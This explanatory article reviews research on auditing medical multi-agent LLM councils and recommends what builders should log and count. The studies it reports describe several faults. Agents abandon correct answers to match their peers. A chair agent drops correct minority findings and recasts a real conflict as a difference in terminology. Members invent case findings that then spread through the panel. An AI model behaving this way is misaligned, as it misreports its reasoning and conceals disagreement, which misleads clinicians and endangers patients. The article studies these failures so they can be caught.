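A council's final score doesn't show how discussion changed its answers. If the members abandon five right answers and correct five wrong ones during discussion, the council scores the same as if they had never talked. To tell these cases apart, a builder needs the log, which is the saved text of every answer, review and revision.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined the discussions in six medical systems. They ran 14,400 cases, some with images, and used a separate language model to check the discussions for ten kinds of failure. In 98.4% of cases, members repeated their first views during the discussion instead of going back to the case. Medical experts checked 400 of the separate model's verdicts. They rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged and found six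 failures among the 200 verdicts where it had flagged none, so about a quarter of its flags may be false alarms. The systems' effect on accuracy varied, and many scored below a single model when that model was already strong.

### Members who give up a right answer

A council member that reads two answers that disagree with its own may count them as two separate pieces of evidence, even if both come from the same mistake. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* measured how often this happens. Three copies of a model, each playing a different specialist, answered an exam question separately, then read a short summary of all three analyses and answered again. The researchers repeated this with three models on American and Vietnamese questions.

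When the copies split two to one, the lone copy switched to the majority's answer 59% to 72% of the time if it was right and 63% to 78% of the time if it was wrong. It therefore switched almost as often when it was right. On these questions, the accuracy of the final answers ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 1.6 points above that of the majority of the first votes.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) also found that models were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member shared it. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested the effect of peer agreement directly by giving a copy of GPT-4o constructed answers from four peers. The copy ended with the right answer 14% of the time when one peer was right, 61% when two were, and 89% when three were.

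But a changed answer isn't always a sign of conformity. Hao and colleagues also asked the copies to reconsider without showing them any other answers. On general exam questions on which five copies had disagreed, 37% of the individual answers still changed. Of the answers that stayed the same in this control, 29% changed to a peer's answer when the copy saw what the others had chosen. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

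Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the others' full reasoning corrected 107 of the group's 4,900 majority answers and made another 107 wrong, so the group's accuracy was the same. It also used 57% more tokens.

The warning sign in the log is a member changing its answer without giving a new reason. For the woman with suspected giant cell arteritis, a member might first recommend steroids today because she could go blind, then agree with its colleagues about waiting for the blood results. The revision is worth checking if the member cites no new finding and doesn't address the risk of blindness it raised earlier.

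Hao and colleagues tried discouraging members from adopting peers' answers, whether right or wrong. This prevented good changes as well as bad ones and did not detectably improve accuracy. Discussing fewer cases was a more useful remedy in the consultation study. The researchers took five separate answers from one model, accepted any answer that at least four shared, and sent only the remaining questions to the panel. On the American questions, this was 1.2 to 4.2 points more accurate than consulting the panel on every question. But it was no more accurate than a plain vote among the five answers, so most of the benefit seems to have come from avoiding discussion.

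### A right finding that the chair drops

The chair can leave out a correct answer even if a member sticks to it. Zhu and colleagues describe a brain scan on which one member, playing a radiologist, correctly saw enlarged ventricles. Two others read the ventricles as normal, and the final answer matched their reading. In another case, two specialists kept one reading of a pelvic scan, but the chair chose a different answer, following the member labelled "Radiology" even though the label gave that member no extra knowledge.

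A correct minority view disappeared in this way in 5.1% of all cases. The rate was about 4% when the answers were first combined and 17% to 19% in the second and third rounds. The extra rounds may not have caused the increase, because the cases that reach them are probably the hardest for the members. The flagship eye council also rejected correct diagnoses, at least twice when half its members had given them.

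A chair can also hide a disagreement when everyone chooses the same answer. In one audited case, three specialists chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the chair described the conflict as a difference in terminology. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) describes a similar pattern in ordinary debate, where members contradicted each other less after reading each other's answers, but their reasoning also had less in common.

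A builder can catch dropped findings by listing every urgent step and important finding in the members' answers and checking whether each appears in the final answer. A missing item isn't always an error, but the chair should have a reason for leaving it out. Lu and colleagues made this check easier in the CAMP system by having each specialist attach a quotation from the patient's record to every vote. The researchers show cases where the model acting as the attending physician used these quotations to choose a correct diagnosis that most of the specialists had rejected, but a few chosen examples don't show how often it also sided with a mistaken minority.

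*The Consistency Illusion* tested a stricter format, in which members state each claim separately with its grounds, then say whether they agree with each claim the others made. Their reasoning became easier to compare. Part of the measured improvement may be superficial, since a member that has to answer a claim will repeat some of its words. The format should still help a human reader spot claims that no member answered.

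### Agreement mistaken for confidence

Sometimes no member has the right answer to begin with. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, took eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. All eight agreed immediately on 746 questions from MedQA, the licensing-exam collection, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79% were wrong. A small model trained for medical reasoning did better on MedQA, with 6.2% of its unanimous answers wrong. Because the rate differs between models, a builder has to measure it for the models in use.

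When all eight copies of a model agree, their votes look the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so Wang and colleagues looked for signs of error in the copies' reasons. They expected copies with real knowledge to cite the same mechanism, and copies that share a misconception to each invent a different justification. Their measure of how well the reasons supported each other was only weakly informative. It ranked a right unanimous answer above a wrong one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

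The system also challenged each unanimous answer by searching the medical literature for evidence against it and having the eight copies answer again with that evidence. With neutral instructions, the majority changed on 12% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones, which implies about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones out of the 746. The challenge therefore missed 88 of the 100 errors. An answer that changed had about a 34% chance of having been wrong, compared with 13% for all unanimous answers. That is high enough to justify a human check but not to replace the answer automatically.

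An instruction to play devil's advocate, without any new evidence, changed none of the 746 majorities. Builders who plan to assign one member to disagree may see little effect, because the assignment doesn't give that member new evidence.

### When disagreement should bring in a clinician

Disagreement is still a useful warning if the builder measures it before the members talk. In the consultation study, discussion raised the share of American questions on which Qwen3-32B's three copies were unanimous from 81% to 97%, while the accuracy of their unanimous answers fell from 90% to 85%. The final votes no longer distinguished the easy questions from the ones that had divided the copies. Across the three models, unanimous final answers to these questions were right 81% to 94% of the time if the copies had agreed from the start, and 58% to 63% of the time if they had first split two to one.

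The researchers measured the warning value as the chance that a wrong answer had less agreement behind it than a right one, with ties counting half. It was 62% to 69% before discussion and 54% to 57% afterwards, close to the 50% expected by chance. In a simulation where only wrong dissenters changed their votes, it stayed at 61% to 68%. The drop therefore came from dissenters giving way whether they were right or wrong, rather than from growing agreement alone.

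A hospital could miss many more errors if it measured agreement by the final votes instead of the first. If Qwen3-32B's panel answered 1,000 questions like these and a clinician took over the 200 with the least agreement, measuring agreement by the first votes would leave about 82 wrong answers among the other 800. Using the final votes would leave 124, and picking the 200 at random would leave about 134.

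Checking the first votes can also save money. When the system stopped as soon as the first three answers matched, it averaged 4.5 to 7 model calls instead of nine, and its accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full procedure's. Neither using three different models nor letting members read each other's full analyses prevented the loss of warning value.

These tests used multiple-choice questions, and disagreements are harder to count in open answers. Disagreements can also be too common to act on. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), three models received the same patient information and chose whether to make a diagnosis, ask for more information or hand over to a clinician. Even with all the evidence, at least two chose differently in 37 of 50 situations. A hospital that called a doctor for every such disagreement would call one in about three-quarters of cases.

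Copies of one model can agree on a decision that would divide physicians. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared models with physicians on decisions that require choosing between values. Each model gave nearly the same answer every time, and the small variations in its answers had no clear relation to how divided the physicians were. Five identical recommendations from one model are therefore poor evidence that five doctors would agree.

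### Revisions that all go the same way

Members can also change their views together without splitting. *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a medRxiv preprint on councils that estimated whether intensive-care patients would die. Specialist agents could review and revise the estimates, and the researchers compared the results with a fixed vote on two sets of 1,607 patient encounters.

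The agents revised their estimates in 84% of encounters in one set and 56% in the other. The average estimated risk of death rose by 8.1 and 5.4 percentage points. Revision changed the predicted outcome in 761 cases, and in 757 of them the change was from survival to death. The revised answers listed more supporting evidence but mentioned contrary evidence less often, by 21.6 points in one set and 7.5 in the other. They took 1.5 to 2 times as long to produce.

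Yesil reports no clear improvement in the area under the curve, but that measure can't detect a shared drift, since adding 8 percentage points to every patient's estimated risk would leave it unchanged. A builder also needs to compare the average estimate with the share of patients who died. A rise in the council's average estimate from 13% to 21% would make the estimates worse if 12% of patients died, but would be a correction if 20% did. The one-sided pattern of revisions is a reason to make this comparison, but it doesn't prove that the council made an error.

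The simplest remedy is a fixed vote without revision, which the study used as its comparison. A builder who wants to keep the discussion could require each model that revises its answer to state the strongest finding against the new answer, though the study did not test this.

A single false fact can also start a drift. In one of the cases audited by Zhu and colleagues, a member chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. Later members based their reasoning on the imagined operation, and the panel unanimously chose a wrong answer. Members made unsupported statements about the case in 16.6% of the audited cases. The sign of this error is a finding that appears in the discussion but not in the vignette. Once the false finding has spread, more discussion is unlikely to help, and Zhu and colleagues recommend rechecking the source or starting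 again with the correct facts.

### Bias that a panel inherits

One member's bias can persist even after it consults another member. In *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses*, Hassan, Liu and colleagues set up conversations in which GPT-4.1 played a patient, a doctor and a specialist whom the doctor could consult. They added a bias to the doctor's prompt, such as a recent memory of a similar patient with cancer, or discomfort with a patient's sexual orientation.

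Without added bias, the doctor got 80% of MedQA cases and 52% of *New England Journal of Medicine* cases right. A prompt that encouraged settling on a diagnosis too early (premature closure) cut accuracy on MedQA to 48%, and a prompt about the patient's race cut it to 56%. On the journal cases, a prompt about weight reduced accuracy to 28%, and one that encouraged following the crowd reduced it to 24%.

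Each condition had only 25 cases per collection, so the fall from 80% to 48% was a difference of eight cases. All 33 biases lowered accuracy on both collections, but this is weaker evidence than 33 independent comparisons would be, because every comparison within a collection used the same 25 baseline results. If the baseline score was high by chance, every bias would look harmful. The researchers also told the model to be biased. Their results show that the option of consulting a specialist didn't reliably undo a bias, but they don't show how biased a medical council is without such instructions.

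The number of tests ordered was a poor sign of lost accuracy, since the prompts that hurt accuracy most were not those that changed testing most. A more direct check is to run the same vignette twice with one medically irrelevant detail changed, such as the patient's race or income, and compare the plans. Age would be the wrong detail to change in a vignette about giant cell arteritis. The disease affects people over 50, so changing the woman's age from 74 to 34 should change the answer.

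#### Assigning a member to object

*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (2024) was an early attempt to correct bias with a panel. The researchers chose 16 cases in which a cognitive bias had led real doctors to a wrong diagnosis. GPT-4 Turbo played a junior doctor who gave the first diagnosis, a colleague who argued against it, a senior doctor who looked for biases, and a recorder. The researchers ran each case five times. The first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs, but after discussion the correct diagnosis was among the top two in 61 of them.

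That result overstates what the roles achieved. The prompt told the junior doctor to make quick assumptions, and the case descriptions stopped at the point where the real doctors had gone wrong. The final answer also had two chances to be right, compared with one for the first answer. Since no run began with a correct diagnosis, the study couldn't show how often an objector would talk the panel out of one. A simpler panel without the senior doctor got 51 of 80 right, so the discussion of biases accounted for at most ten of the 61.

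Lu and colleagues later tested a devil's advocate on 2,000 hospital records, many of which a single model already handled correctly. It improved or worsened results depending on the model used. Compared with one model working alone, it raised the share of records with exactly the right set of diagnoses from 44% to 57% with Llama and from 50% to 66% with Gemma, but lowered it from 60% to 47% with GPT-OSS.

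*Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) proposes a more careful version called the Catfish Agent, which varies how often and how forcefully it objects depending on the difficulty of the case and the level of agreement. Newer systems still anchor, or hold on to early impressions. In *RealICU* (2026), intensive-care agents kept their early interpretations of patients even after later evidence contradicted those interpretations.

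### How an error reaches the doctor

Even trained and experienced doctors may not reject a council's bad advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

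Physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three vignettes that contained it, it lowered them by about 28 points. It also reduced the share of first-choice diagnoses that were correct from 90.5% to 76.1%.

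This over-reliance on automated advice is called automation bias. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice was worse than none. It also tested one model's advice, not a council's. A doctor might trust a council more because several models seem to have checked the answer, which would be dangerous if the models only repeated one another.

Experience only partly protects doctors against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%. Explanations may not help much. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomized study in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice.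 Doctors can also leave out good recommendations, as the 101 physicians in the NOHARM study did.

One remedy has worked in a randomized trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six vignettes with ChatGPT-5.1 advice that again contained three deliberate errors. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, averaged across three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't separate the effects of the two additions, but it suggests that some council members could rate the answer separately instead of helping to write it, and so show the doctor which recommendations to check more carefully.

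A council can also withhold uncertain advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a diagnostic model that withheld some of its predictions from clinicians. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more missed disease. When a council hands a case to a doctor, it should therefore state clearly that it has not reached a reliable answer, so that the doctor doesn't take the lack of advice as reassurance.

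### What to log and count

- **First answers:** Save every member's diagnosis and plan before it reads anyone else's. Count how often the members split, and how often they are wrong when they all agree.
- **Changed answers:** Save each revision with its stated reason. Count changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, then compare them with the changes the same members make when they reconsider alone.
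- **Dropped steps:** List the urgent steps that any member recommended. Have a clinician review the ones missing from the final plan.
- **Invented findings:** Count statements about the patient that the vignette doesn't support, and note which member introduced each one.
- **Direction of revisions:** For risks and urgency levels, count the moves up and down, then compare the final estimates with what happened to the patients.
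- **Irrelevant details:** Run some vignettes in pairs that differ only in a medically irrelevant detail. Count the plans that change, and compare that number with the changes between two runs of an identical vignette.
- **Referrals to a clinician:** Record the share of cases the council hands over, and the error rates among those it hands over and those it keeps.
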